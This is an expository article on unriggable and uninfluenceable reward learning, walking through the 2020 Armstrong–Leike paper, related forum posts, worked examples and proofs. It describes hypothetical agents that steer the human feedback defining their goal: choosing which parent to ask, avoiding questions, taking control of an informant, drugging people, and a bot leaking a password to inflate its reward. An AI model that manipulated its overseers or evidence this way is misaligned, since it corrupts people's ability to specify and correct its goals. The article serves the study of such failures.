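# Uninfluenceable and Unriggable Reward Learning

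## An agent that learns its goal while acting on it

In reward learning, an artificial agent works out its goal from evidence, usually supplied by people, instead of having a programmer specify the goal in advance. If the agent acts while it learns, its actions can affect that evidence, and it may benefit from steering the learning toward a goal that is easier to achieve. A learning process is unriggable if no way of acting changes the expected outcome of the learning, and uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined both properties in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and proved theorems that link them.

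In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores what an agent does, and the agent adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Good reward functions are hard to write. Designers usually start with a simple proxy for what they want, see the agent find an easy way to score well without doing what they intended, patch the function, and repeat. One way to avoid this cycle is to have the agent learn the reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Other methods have a person judge the agent's behaviour as it develops. Armstrong and colleagues count these among the most powerful methods, since the person can correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit.

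Designers usually collect human judgements, fit a reward function to them, and only then set an agent to maximise it, so the agent's actions can't alter the judgements. The 2020 paper considers a "one life" agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. The person's next answer determines what will count as success, and the agent's behaviour can affect that answer, so human feedback becomes another thing to optimise. The forum post *Reward function learning the value function* likens the change to swapping a read-only list of right answers for a read-write one, and warns that a read-only list can easily become read-write as the agent grows more powerful.

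The steering can be mundane. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) considers an agent that learns its values by asking questions. The agent could choose whom to ask, wait until the respondent is tired, or word the question ambiguously. If it generalises from simple cases, it could also choose cases that lead to the values it prefers. For example, many people will pull a lever that diverts a train onto one person but will refuse to push someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. Bribes, threats and seizing the communication channel are more extreme forms of the same steering. The agent only needs to be able to predict the answers it will get.

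### Histories, environments and learning processes

At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation o, both from finite sets. A history of length m is the sequence hₘ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ, and h₀ is the empty history. Every episode lasts exactly n steps, so a complete history is written hₙ. The fixed length is convenient, but not every theory of agents can assume it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study agents with some hypotheses that predict only a finite first part of the history, so the theorist has to decide what value to give an interrupted history.

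A policy π gives the probability of each action after each history. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each history and action. Together they fix the probability of any history:

P(hₘ | π, μ) = ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, π) · P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁aᵢ, μ)

The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the chance that the policy picks the action at that step and the chance that the environment returns the observation that follows.

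The agent does not know which environment it is in. Its prior ξ assigns an initial probability to each environment in some set, and Bayes' rule revises those probabilities as the history grows:

P(μ | hₘ, ξ) = P(hₘ | μ) · P(μ | ξ) / P(hₘ | ξ)

The agent shifts probability toward environments that made its observations more likely. The term P(hₘ | μ) takes the actions in the history as given, so the agent's choice of actions is not itself evidence about the environment.

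A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history. (Textbooks often attach rewards to single steps and call the total the return; the results carry over.) A learning process ρ then gives a probability distribution over reward functions for each complete history:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

This is the probability that R is the right reward function, once the whole episode has gone as hₙ describes. The definition is deliberately permissive. A careful interview with the user counts as a learning process, and so does a lever that the agent pulls to set its own goal. It is often handy to average the candidates, which gives the expected reward function:

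e_ρ(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R

The average weights each reward function by its probability after hₙ, and the result is itself a reward function. If the agent assigns probability 1/2 to each of two reward functions after some history, e_ρ scores everything halfway between them.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows ρ and all the relevant probabilities, so the pathologies they describe do not come from the agent misunderstanding how it learns.

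### The child and its parents

The paper's running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The episode has a single step, in which the child asks its mother (M) or father (F) and is told either banker (B) or doctor (D). This gives four complete histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. The banker reward function R_B gives a reward of 10 on every history and the doctor reward function R_D gives 1, because the example assumes that reward is easier to earn in banking. The learning process treats the first answer as final, putting probability 1 on R_B after MB or FB and on R_D after MD or FD.

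There are four possible environments, named by the answers the parents would give, the mother's first.

| Environment | Reward if the child asks its mother | Reward if the child asks its father |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 10 | 10 |
| BD | 10 | 1 |
| DB | 1 | 10 |
| DD | 1 | 1 |

To say which question the child should ask, one needs the value of a policy under a learning process. The 2020 paper defines it as the expected score by whichever reward function the agent ends up with:

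V(hₘ, ρ, π, ξ) = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) · R(hₙ)

Given the history so far, a policy's value is the average score of the ways the episode might still end, weighted by how likely each ending is under that policy. An ending's score is the average reward it gets from every reward function the agent might hold at that point, weighted by each function's probability. This score is the expected reward function e_ρ(hₙ) applied to hₙ, so two learning processes with the same expected reward function always lead to the same behaviour.

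Suppose the child gives BD a probability of 0.4, DB a probability of 0.1, and BB and DD 0.25 each. The mother will say "banker" with probability 0.65, so asking her is worth 0.65 × 10 + 0.35 × 1 = 6.85. The father will say it with probability 0.35, so asking him is worth 4.15. In general, asking the mother is worth 9 × (P(BD) − P(DB)) more than asking the father, so the environments in which the parents agree don't affect the difference.

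Each reward function gives the same reward on all four histories, so the child cannot get more reward as a banker or as a doctor by acting differently. Its preference for asking its mother is purely a preference for acquiring one goal over the other.

### Why the final reward function keeps the score

The trouble might come from judging a whole episode, including its early steps, by a reward function that the agent adopts only at the end, so *Reward function learning the value function* tests alternatives on a household robot that can either cook or wash. The cooking reward function gives 1 for cooking two pizzas, the washing reward function gives 0.5 for washing away one mud splatter, and both subtract 0.05 for each turn. A lever one square to the west sets the robot's goal to washing, and a lever two squares to the east sets it to cooking. Until the robot has visited either lever, its goal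 is an even mixture of the two. Under the definition above, its best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk east to set its goal to cooking, and switch itself off, for a total of 0.8.

If the robot counts only future rewards, it begins with the same plan but abandons it after cooking the pizzas. Their reward is then in the past, so the robot has nothing to gain from the long walk to the cooking lever. It washes the mud instead and finishes with 0.6, or with 0.25 if it goes to the washing lever first. A robot that foresees this change acts against its later self by washing the mud away at the start, so that it will have no use for the washing goal afterwards. It still gets 0.65.

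A robot that judges the future by its current estimate of its goal does no better. In this version, the levers are in the rooms where the robot works. While undecided, the robot plans to cook and then wash, which it values at 0.6. But cooking sets its goal to cooking alone, so it then shuts down without washing, an outcome worth only 0.45 by its original estimate.

The last variant scores each reward by the robot's estimate at that moment. This robot is consistent over time, but few people would call its behavior learning. It sets its goal to cooking, cooks, walks across to set its goal to washing, washes, and collects 1.05.

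The post concludes that agents should be scored by their final reward function, and its examples support this. But under this rule, the robot still cooked first and then went to pull the lever that made cooking the right goal. Scoring by the final reward function makes an agent consistent, but it doesn't stop the agent from manipulating the evidence about its goal. Preventing that requires restrictions on the reward-learning process, ρ.

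### From Dewey to the 2020 paper

LessWrong's *Value Learning* credits Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) with the proposal that an agent should learn its values. Dewey's agent has a probability distribution over utility functions, which score outcomes as reward functions do, and rules for updating that distribution from its interaction history. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, evaluating each possible future with the distribution it would have in that future. The forum commentary *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone that must deliver a sandwich to your home or your office. The drone does not know where you are but can find out at a small loss of utility. Its current utility function is an even mix of the two possibilities, so it rates both addresses equally and treats checking as a waste. It has a reason to check only if it evaluates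 the trip with the utility function it will have afterwards.

According to the same commentary, Dewey remarked that the agent cannot deliberately raise the probability of a favoured utility function if the distribution is well behaved. In the commentary's view, this probably doesn't help much with safety unless we already understand and trust the overarching utility function. The guarantee no longer holds if people supply the updates and the agent's actions can influence them. The commentary's thought experiment is to imagine a button that rewrites human brains and ask whether pressing it would have positive expected utility for the agent.

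Armstrong's 2015 paper addressed this gap. In it, each utility function u has some probability P(C(u)) of being the correct one, and that probability may differ from world to world. His test case, based on a comedy sketch, is an agent that assigns equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can ask for guidance first.

In the naïve version of the problem, the agent scores its future actions by its present values. If it asks, it will produce either one cake or three deaths with equal probability. Because it is currently undecided, it gives each cake or death half weight, so asking has an expected value of 1. If it does not ask, it produces three deaths, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. Armstrong notes that this mistake is easy to make without realising it, and that it is partly present in Dewey's paper. Scoring actions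 by the agent's future values fixes the mistake, because asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

The repair does not fix the sophisticated version of the problem. If the agent has already deduced that it would hear "cake", then asking is certain to lead to one cake and a utility of 1. Not asking leaves its values evenly split, so it chooses three deaths at half weight, for an expected utility of 1.5 again. The agent avoids the question because it can foresee the answer. If cake were the easier option, it would be keen to ask and would give up some utility to get the confirmation.

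Armstrong's remedy comes from ordinary Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian who is about to see some evidence cannot expect it to move a probability in a known direction: the possible later probabilities, each weighted by its chance of coming about, average out to the present one. He asks the same of values, for every utility function u and every action a:

E(P(C(u) | a)) = P(C(u))

No action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. This condition is called "conservation of expected ethics". The agent can still change its beliefs drastically, since an answer may move the probability of "cake" from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but it must not be able to tell beforehand in which direction the probability will move.

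The same paper shows that the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is which before it acts. Suppose too that, if it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the right option is the hard one. Cake and death are perfectly symmetrical here, so each keeps an expected probability of 0.5 and the equation holds. Yet asking lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, and it will again prefer not to know. The question leaves the overall probability of "cake is right" alone and changes its probability *given that cake is easy*. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to cover every fact f:

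E(P(C(u) | f, a)) = P(C(u) | f)

Whatever fact one supposes to be true, no action may shift the expected probability of any utility function under that supposition.

He did not know how to build such an agent, and suspected that the stronger condition might be too strict to be useful. The paper instead describes an "indifferent" agent, which maximises one utility function until it receives a signal to adopt another. A constant added to its utility cancels any expected gain or loss from the switch, so the agent has no reason to block or provoke the change. But it also has no reason to maintain the mechanism people use to change it, and it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

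The 2020 paper returns to the probabilistic approach but starts more broadly. Armstrong's earlier agent began with probabilities that a utility function was correct in a given world. A learning process ρ needs only the history, so the theory can describe a child who keeps asking until they get the answer they like as well as one who finds something out. Unriggability is the paper's close counterpart to conservation of expected ethics. It concerns the expected reward function e_ρ and must hold after every partial history. Some learning processes are unriggable but still open to manipulation, which parallels the gap between Armstrong's two equations.

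## When the agent can choose what it learns

Suppose an agent has already lived through part of an episode, hₘ. The episode can still end in many ways. Each complete history hₙ leads to an expected reward function e_ρ(hₙ), and each policy makes some complete histories likelier than others. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process ρ unriggable for the prior ξ if, for every partial history hₘ, the average

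Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e_ρ(hₙ)

is the same under every policy π. If two policies give different averages after even one partial history, ρ is riggable.

The formula averages reward functions rather than rewards, so it describes the goal the agent can expect to end up with, but not how well the agent will achieve it. If that goal is a mixture such as 0.5R₁ + 0.5R₂, the agent could read each 0.5 as the probability that the function is right or as a weight for its relative importance. Armstrong (2020) argues in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that the two readings are largely equivalent.

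*Learning and manipulating learning*, the forum post that introduced the 2020 paper, illustrates the condition with a coin that has been tossed but that the agent has not yet seen. The right reward function is R_H if the coin landed heads and R_T if it landed tails. If the agent looks, it will become certain of one or the other, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, it will stay evenly divided between them. Both policies give the same average, (R_H + R_T)/2. But if the agent can turn the coin over by hand, the process is riggable, because setting the coin to heads gives an average of R_H and setting it to tails gives R_T.

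Riggability depends on the prior as well as on ρ. The child who takes the first parent's answer as final will hear "banker" from its mother with probability P(BB) + P(BD) and from its father with probability P(BB) + P(DB). These probabilities are equal exactly when P(BD) = P(DB), so the same rule for learning from parents is unriggable under some priors and riggable under others. Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests reading unriggability as a zero average treatment effect, which means that the intervention (the agent's decision) does not change the outcome (its reward function) on average.

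Unriggability restricts only the learning process. A process that returns the same reward function whatever happens is unriggable, even if that function is a bad one. A reader commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning* points out that the function could reward human smiles, which would give the agent a reason to drug people.

### Why the expected goal cannot drift

If ρ is unriggable, every policy gives the same average after hₘ, so that average can serve as the agent's current goal. Armstrong and colleagues write it e_ρ(hₘ, ξ). This extends the expected reward function from complete histories to partial ones. It also leads to a rule for single steps. For any action a that the agent might take next,

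Σₒ P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e_ρ(hₘao, ξ) = e_ρ(hₘ, ξ)

The left side groups the possible futures by the next observation o and averages them, which gives the average for a policy that starts with action a. Since all policies have the same average, the result must be the current goal. So e_ρ is a martingale whichever action the agent picks, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present value.

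This is the counterpart of the Bayesian rule behind Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which says that expecting evidence cannot by itself shift a belief. LessWrong's *Conservation of expected evidence* also calls the rule the law of iterated expectations, and stresses that it applies to the size of a change as well as its direction. If someone is 80% sure that an experiment will raise their confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, then in the other 20% of cases it must lower their confidence to 0.1.

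This rule is a theorem for a Bayesian, but the designer of a learning process has to ensure that it holds. The theorem applies to any one policy. The child from the earlier example can put the probability of becoming a banker at 0.65 if it has settled on asking its mother, or 0.35 if it has settled on asking its father. Both figures obey the rule, but the child can choose between them by choosing which parent to ask. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong traces part of the problem to events such as "the coin will show heads in two hours", which have no well-defined probability for an agent that may flip the coin itself.

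An earlier post, *Reward function learning*, used this conflict to define unriggability. It called a learning process unriggable if it is both Bayesian, meaning the current estimate equals the expected later estimate, and independent of policy. The household robot with levers that set its goal to cooking or washing can have either property but not both. If its estimate stays at an even mixture until it reaches a lever, the estimate is independent of policy. It isn't Bayesian, though, because a robot planning to walk to the cooking lever already knows which way the estimate will change. An estimate that anticipates the lever is Bayesian but changes whenever the plan does. The conflict disappears when the post replaces the levers with an owner who has already decided what the robot should do. The robot considers cooking and washing equally likely to be the owner's wish, and visiting the owner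 reveals the decision without affecting it.

This also settles the earlier question of whether to score a reward by the robot's estimate at the time or by its final reward function. The choice mattered a great deal with the levers, but *Reward function learning* proves that with an unriggable process the two scores differ only by a constant that no later action can change. Ignoring the penalty for each turn, a robot that cooks two pizzas while undecided gets 0.5 by its estimate at the time. By its final reward function it will get either 1 or 0 with equal probability, which also averages 0.5. The robot no longer gains by walking to a lever just to justify the pizzas it has cooked. It can also learn by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from rewards as they arrive. Q-learning fails with the levers because the robot doesn't know how much reward the pizzas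 earned until the episode is over.

### Evidence and endorsement

In the comments under the same post, Armstrong and a reader debated whether ordinary good practice would be enough. The reader proposed that the system should ask people whichever questions have the highest value of information. If it already knew how a person would answer, it would learn little from asking and so wouldn't ask. Armstrong replied that this was the whole problem if the designers had programmed "ask a human" as an endorsement of a course of action and not as a response to a real need for information. A system that needs the endorsement has every reason to ask even when it can foresee the answer. The reader also suggested that the system's estimates of what people want should conserve expected evidence, so that it could never expect a series of questions to raise the score of a particular outcome. Armstrong answered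 that this was his definition of unriggability.

It can be hard to tell from a description whether a learning process is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* returns to the choice between cake and death and adds two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. The AI might immediately ask a random guard and take his answer as final. Or it might investigate until it is certain which guard is truthful, then take that guard's answer as final. Only the second method is riggable, though it sounds more careful. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that the red guard is truthful and expects him to say "cake", but death would be much easier to maximise. It can stop investigating just short of certainty and avoid ever committing to cake. A powerful AI could use the time to take control of the red guard and make him say "death".

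Asking at random removes that opportunity. After hearing "cake", the AI knows that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is a liar and people prefer death. This eliminates half of the possibilities, so the AI has learnt something about the world, though perhaps not what its designers wanted.

### The price of steering

The simplest riggable case is a child who already knows what both parents will say. If all the prior probability is on BD, the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", so only the histories MB and FD can occur. The average reward function is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if it asks the father, so the child can choose its career by choosing whom to ask.

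So far the child loses no reward by doing this, since each reward function gives the same reward whichever parent the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore subtract 1 from both reward functions when the child asks the mother.

| What the child does | Score by R_B | Score by R_D | Reward function it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks its mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Asks its father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

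Under either reward function, asking the father scores 1 more than asking the mother. But the child compares its score of 9 as a banker who asked its mother with its score of 1 as a doctor who asked its father, so it asks its mother. It would do the same for any penalty below 9 on asking her.

The paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty. Let im(ρ), the image of ρ, be the set of reward functions to which ρ gives a non-zero probability after at least one complete history. A policy π′ sacrifices reward with certainty to a policy π after hₘ if

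R(hₙ) > R(h′ₙ)

for every R in im(ρ), every complete history hₙ that can follow under π, and every complete history h′ₙ that can follow under π′. The worst result of π has to beat the best result of π′ by every reward function the agent might learn, so π′ can't be excused as a gamble or as a compromise between rival goals.

A comment under the forum post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either give a person heroin or first ask whether they want to try it. If it gives them the drug, it will see their ecstasy and adopt a reward function that gives a reward of 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will adopt one that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking. Asking has the higher reward under both functions, but the agent compares the 5 it would get for giving heroin with the 1 it would get for asking, so it gives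 the person heroin. The commenter found it odd that the agent knows how its action will change its reward function. In the paper's gridworld experiments, the same knowledge leads one agent to walk across the grid to ask a pointless question and another to avoid asking at all.

### An unriggable process usually rules this out

By Proposition 6 of the 2020 paper, an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty if it follows a policy π^ρ that maximises its value. Suppose, for contradiction, that after some history π^ρ does sacrifice reward to another policy π. Then for every reward function R in the image, the worst result of π scores higher than the best result of π^ρ, and one can choose a threshold g(R) between them. If the agent ends up with a mixture of reward functions, mixing their thresholds in the same proportions gives a threshold that is still below every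 result of π and above every result of π^ρ.

Now average over all the ways the episode might end. The value of π is above its average threshold, and the value of π^ρ is below its own. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and the proof concludes that they have the same average threshold, G. Hence

V(π) > G > V(π^ρ)

which contradicts the assumption that π^ρ maximises value.

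The step to a common G needs a condition that the paper does not state. Two policies can produce the same average reward function by mixing different reward functions, and the average threshold can then differ between the policies. This can happen with four reward functions, but not with only R_B and R_D, because their average determines the proportions in which they were mixed. Suppose an agent chooses action a or b and then sees x or y, each with probability 1/2.

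| Learnt after | Reward function | Score on ax | Score on ay | Score on bx | Score on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | R₁ | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| ay | R₂ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bx | R₃ | 3 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| by | R₄ | 3 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

The process is unriggable because R₁ and R₂ average to (3, 3, 0, 0), and so do R₃ and R₄. Action a earns 1 whatever the agent sees, because the agent learns R₁ on ax and R₂ on ay. The same calculation gives 2 for action b. So the agent chooses b, even though every result of a scores higher than every result of b under all four reward functions.

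The proof does hold if the reward functions in the image are affinely independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. It also holds if no policy can change the probability of any single reward function, which is a stronger condition than the paper's definition of unriggability (Definition 3). Either condition makes the average thresholds equal.

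### Relabelling the reward functions

A riggable process need not lead to any sacrifice. The child without the penalty loses nothing by asking its mother. Theorem 7 says that such cases are never far from trouble. It uses an affine relabelling σ, a map from reward functions to reward functions that respects mixtures:

σ((1 − q)R + qR′) = (1 − q)σ(R) + qσ(R′)

The relabelled process σ∘ρ keeps the same learning rule but gives σ(R) the probability that ρ gives R. According to the theorem, ρ is riggable if and only if the optimal agent sacrifices reward with certainty under some affine relabelling.

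One direction follows from Proposition 6 and needs the same extra condition. Relabelling an unriggable process leaves it unriggable, so the optimal agent should not sacrifice reward under any labels. In the example with four reward functions, the agent sacrifices reward even without relabelling.

For the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues build a suitable σ for any riggable ρ:

1. Take the longest possible history hₘ after which two policies have different averages, and call these averages E and E′. After any longer history, the agent's choices no longer affect the average, so the policies must differ in their very next action. Call these actions a and a′.
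2. For every number x, define a reward function Wₓ. It gives x to every complete history in which the agent takes a after hₘ, x + 1 to every one in which it takes a′ there, and 0 to all others.
3. Let σ send every reward function to some Wₓ, preserving mixtures, with E going to W₁ and E′ going to W₋₁. Such a map exists because E and E′ are different.
4. Compare the actions. If the agent takes a, its average reward function is W₁, which gives 1. If it takes a′, its average is W₋₁, which gives −1 + 1 = 0. Any other action gives 0.

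The optimal agent therefore makes hₘ as likely as it can and then takes a. But a′ earns 1 more reward than a under every Wₓ, so taking a is certain to lose reward.

The child example is the smallest case of the construction. Here hₘ is the empty history, a is asking the mother, a′ is asking the father, and the two averages are R_B and R_D. Each Wₓ gives x for asking the mother and x + 1 for asking the father. The penalised reward functions in the table above already have this form, since the banker's is W₉ and the doctor's is W₀. Adding the penalty was a relabelling of the harmless version.

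The theorem doesn't match its proof, because the paper defines an affine map as injective, meaning that it never sends two different reward functions to the same one. The σ in the proof sends every reward function into a family with a single parameter, x, so in general it sends many different reward functions to the same one. Replacing σ(R) with σ(R) + εR, for a small enough number ε, fixes this because the added term keeps the outputs distinct. The comparisons in the proof still hold, since they are all strict and involve finitely many histories and reward functions.

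Even with the repair, the theorem implies little about the original reward functions. The relabelled ones give almost all their reward for what the agent does at a single point in the episode, and they may be unrelated to banking, medicine or anything else a designer had in mind. An agent with a riggable process and its original reward functions might never sacrifice any reward. The theorem shows that the learning rule alone does not prevent such sacrifices, so a designer who relies on it has to show that the particular reward functions are harmless.

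An observer also cannot detect rigging from the agent's behaviour alone. Armstrong and colleagues note that any agent of this kind acts as if it were maximising one fixed reward function, which scores each complete history using the reward function the agent would have learnt from it. For the penalised child, that fixed function gives 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A programmer could have written it deliberately, in which case the child would be right to ask the mother. Asking her is a mistake only if R_B and R_D are supposed to be competing hypotheses about what the child should want, and the parents' answers are supposed to be evidence about which one is correct.

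### The bot that gives away the password

A process can become riggable without any change to the learning rule. Armstrong's example in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* is a bot that controls access to a system. At first it only checks the user's password and lets them in if it is right. The password is evidence about the user, and the bot cannot affect it.

The designers then let the bot look for users and ask them to enter the password. The process is still unriggable as long as the bot only asks, because asking reveals what the user already knows. But because the bot can message users, it can also send them the password.

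If the bot estimates a 0.3 chance that a user knows the password, asking for it gives the bot a 0.3 chance of learning that it should let the user in. If it reveals the password first, that chance is close to 1. Since the bot earns its reward by granting access to users who enter the right password, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them all in. The process is riggable because the bot can choose the contents of its messages. A bot that could only display a fixed request for the password could not rig the process this way.

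## When the reward function is a fact about the world

When the bot could only check passwords, it was learning a fact about the user that it could not change. Armstrong and colleagues base their second property, uninfluenceability, on this idea. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on which environment the agent is in, and the agent learns about the reward function only by learning about the environment.

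The definition uses a new object, η (eta), which gives a probability distribution over reward functions for each environment μ:

P(R | η, μ)

This is the probability that R is the right reward function in μ. The learning process ρ has a different input. It takes a complete history, which the agent can see, whereas η takes an environment, which the agent can't see. The prior ξ connects the two, because Bayes' rule turns a history into probabilities for the environments:

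P(R | hₙ, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The agent averages the probability of R across environments, weighting each environment by its probability given hₙ. The process ρ is uninfluenceable for the prior ξ if some η makes this formula equal to P(R | hₙ, ρ) for every reward function and every complete history. Otherwise, ρ is influenceable.

An environment need not fully determine the reward function. If η gives the banker reward function R_B a probability of 0.7 in some environment, an agent certain that it is in that environment will still give R_B a probability of 0.7, and asking more questions won't change that.

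The paper illustrates the difference with two causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In both, the policy affects the actions, the environment affects the observations, and the actions and observations make up the history. In the first graph, an arrow runs from the complete history to the reward function. This makes the reward function a causal descendant of the policy, so the agent may get a different goal if it acts differently. In the second graph, the arrows into the reward function come from the environment and from η. The history still affects how much reward the agent gets, but no path leads from the policy to the reward function, so the agent's actions can change what it knows about its goal but not the goal itself.

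### Parents who agree

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but not what they think. Its prior gives a probability of 1/2 to BB, where both would say "banker", and 1/2 to DD, where both would say "doctor". Let η give R_B a probability of 1 in BB and the doctor reward function R_D a probability of 1 in DD. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, it must be in BB, so the formula gives R_B a probability of 1. Likewise, if it hears "doctor", the formula gives R_D a probability of 1. The child reaches the same conclusions by taking the first answer as final, so its learning process is uninfluenceable.

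The child's process is uninfluenceable only if its parents can't disagree, which means that BD and DB are both impossible. In BD, the child would learn R_B from its mother and R_D from its father, and η can't give both reward functions a probability of 1 in the same environment. The process is still unriggable whenever BD and DB are equally likely.

The forum post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the case where the parents agree by a common cause. If the parents settled the matter beforehand, both answers come from that decision. A child who reads in its mother's diary that she favours medicine should then expect "doctor" from its father too, so it still can't change its prospects by choosing whom to ask. The common cause could also be a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child approaches and gives its own opinion. The parents' views then no longer matter, but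 the process is still uninfluenceable because the child can't affect what the ghost thinks.

### Why every uninfluenceable process is unriggable

Suppose ρ is uninfluenceable and the agent has already seen hₘ. If it follows π, the probability it can expect to give R at the end of the episode is

Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · P(R | hₙ, ρ)

1. Substitute the definition of an uninfluenceable process:

   = Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

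2. Change the order of the sums. P(R | η, μ) doesn't depend on the history, so it moves outside the inner sum:

   = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

3. The inner sum is the average probability that the agent will later give to μ. By conservation of expected evidence, this equals the probability it gives to μ now:

   = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₘ, ξ)

The policy π does not appear in the last line, so every policy gives the same result.

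Conservation of expected evidence alone did not stop the child in the earlier example from choosing its likely career by choosing whom to ask. Here the third step rules this out because it concerns the environment, which the agent's plans can't change. Two agents with the same prior and history assign the same probability to an environment μ, whatever they plan to do next.

To get unriggability, multiply the result for each R by R itself and add up:

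Σ_hₙ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e_ρ(hₙ) = Σ_μ P(μ | hₘ, ξ) · e_η(μ)

Here e_η(μ) is the average of the reward functions that η assigns to μ. The right side is again the same for every policy, which is the definition of unriggable.

The derivation proves more than unriggability, because it shows that the expected probability of each reward function is fixed, while unriggability requires only that their average is fixed. The earlier process with four reward functions is unriggable but influenceable, because the agent can change the probability of R₁ from 1/2 to 0 by choosing b instead of a. Uninfluenceable processes also meet the extra condition that the proof of Proposition 6 requires, so an optimal agent with such a process never sacrifices reward with certainty.

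The result also holds if the agent learns some fact about the environment. Updating on that fact changes the probabilities of the environments but not η, so the derivation works as before. An earlier forum post by Armstrong, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, describes an uninfluenceable process as "unriggable in all background info about the universe". He wanted this property in 2015, when he strengthened conservation of expected ethics to hold given any fact.

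### Why the agent still asks

An agent that can't influence its goal still has a reason to learn what that goal is. Free information can't lower the expected value of choosing well afterwards. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Frank Ramsey had already sketched the result in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

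Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof, which carries over to reward learning. Let U(j, μ) be the average reward for act j in environment μ, according to the reward functions that η assigns to μ. An agent that acts at once can expect

max_j Σ_e Σ_μ P(e | μ) · P(μ) · U(j, μ)

where e ranges over the observations it could have made first. (Adding up over e makes no difference to an agent that doesn't look, but it makes the comparison easier.) An agent that looks first can expect

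Σ_e max_j Σ_μ P(e | μ) · P(μ) · U(j, μ)

Only the order of the maximum and the sum over e has changed. The first agent must pick a single act for all possible observations, while the second can pick the best act for each one. The second agent could ignore what it saw, so it can't do worse on average. It does strictly better unless some single act is best whatever it sees.

The 2020 paper illustrates this with a gridworld, a small board of squares. The agent starts with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. R_B gives 10 for the money, R_D gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each turn. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. If the parents are sure to agree and both answers are equally likely, going straight for the money has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If the agent could learn the answer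 without using any turns, it could expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 5.4. Walking to the father and back takes two extra turns, which reduces this to 5.2. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in this setting, and it learnt to ask the father and act on his answer. If the penalty for each turn were more than 0.25, going straight for the money would be better.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Skyrms explains that the proof assumes looking changes neither the state of the world nor what the available acts would achieve. In Skyrms's example, from an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry, but he uses it up by lighting it to check.

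The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. For example, a prisoner who expects his captor to make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees has no reason to look. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for vaguer kinds of learning, where the observation doesn't give a clear-cut answer, provided the agent trusts the coming change in its beliefs.

Finally, the proof assumes that the agent does not treat its own choice as evidence about the state. Evidential decision theory breaks this assumption because it values an act partly for what it indicates. In Newcomb's problem, you can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. An experimenter has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. If offered a look inside the opaque box before choosing, an evidential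 decision theorist will presumably refuse. They foresee that they would then take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

An uninfluenceable process in the 2020 framework meets these conditions as long as asking has no side effects in the world. The agent is Bayesian, its actions are not evidence about the environment, and asking does not change η.

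In a riggable process, asking can change how the agent scores its acts. Suppose both parents in the gridworld are certain to say "doctor". Until the agent asks, it counts R_B and R_D as equally likely to be right, so going for the money is worth 4.9. If it asks, it will adopt R_D and can get at most 0.7. It therefore takes the money without asking, which earns −0.1 by the reward function that both parents would have named. The agent would have learned nothing new from the answer. Like Costello's test, asking would have used up what the agent cared about, in this case its uncertainty.

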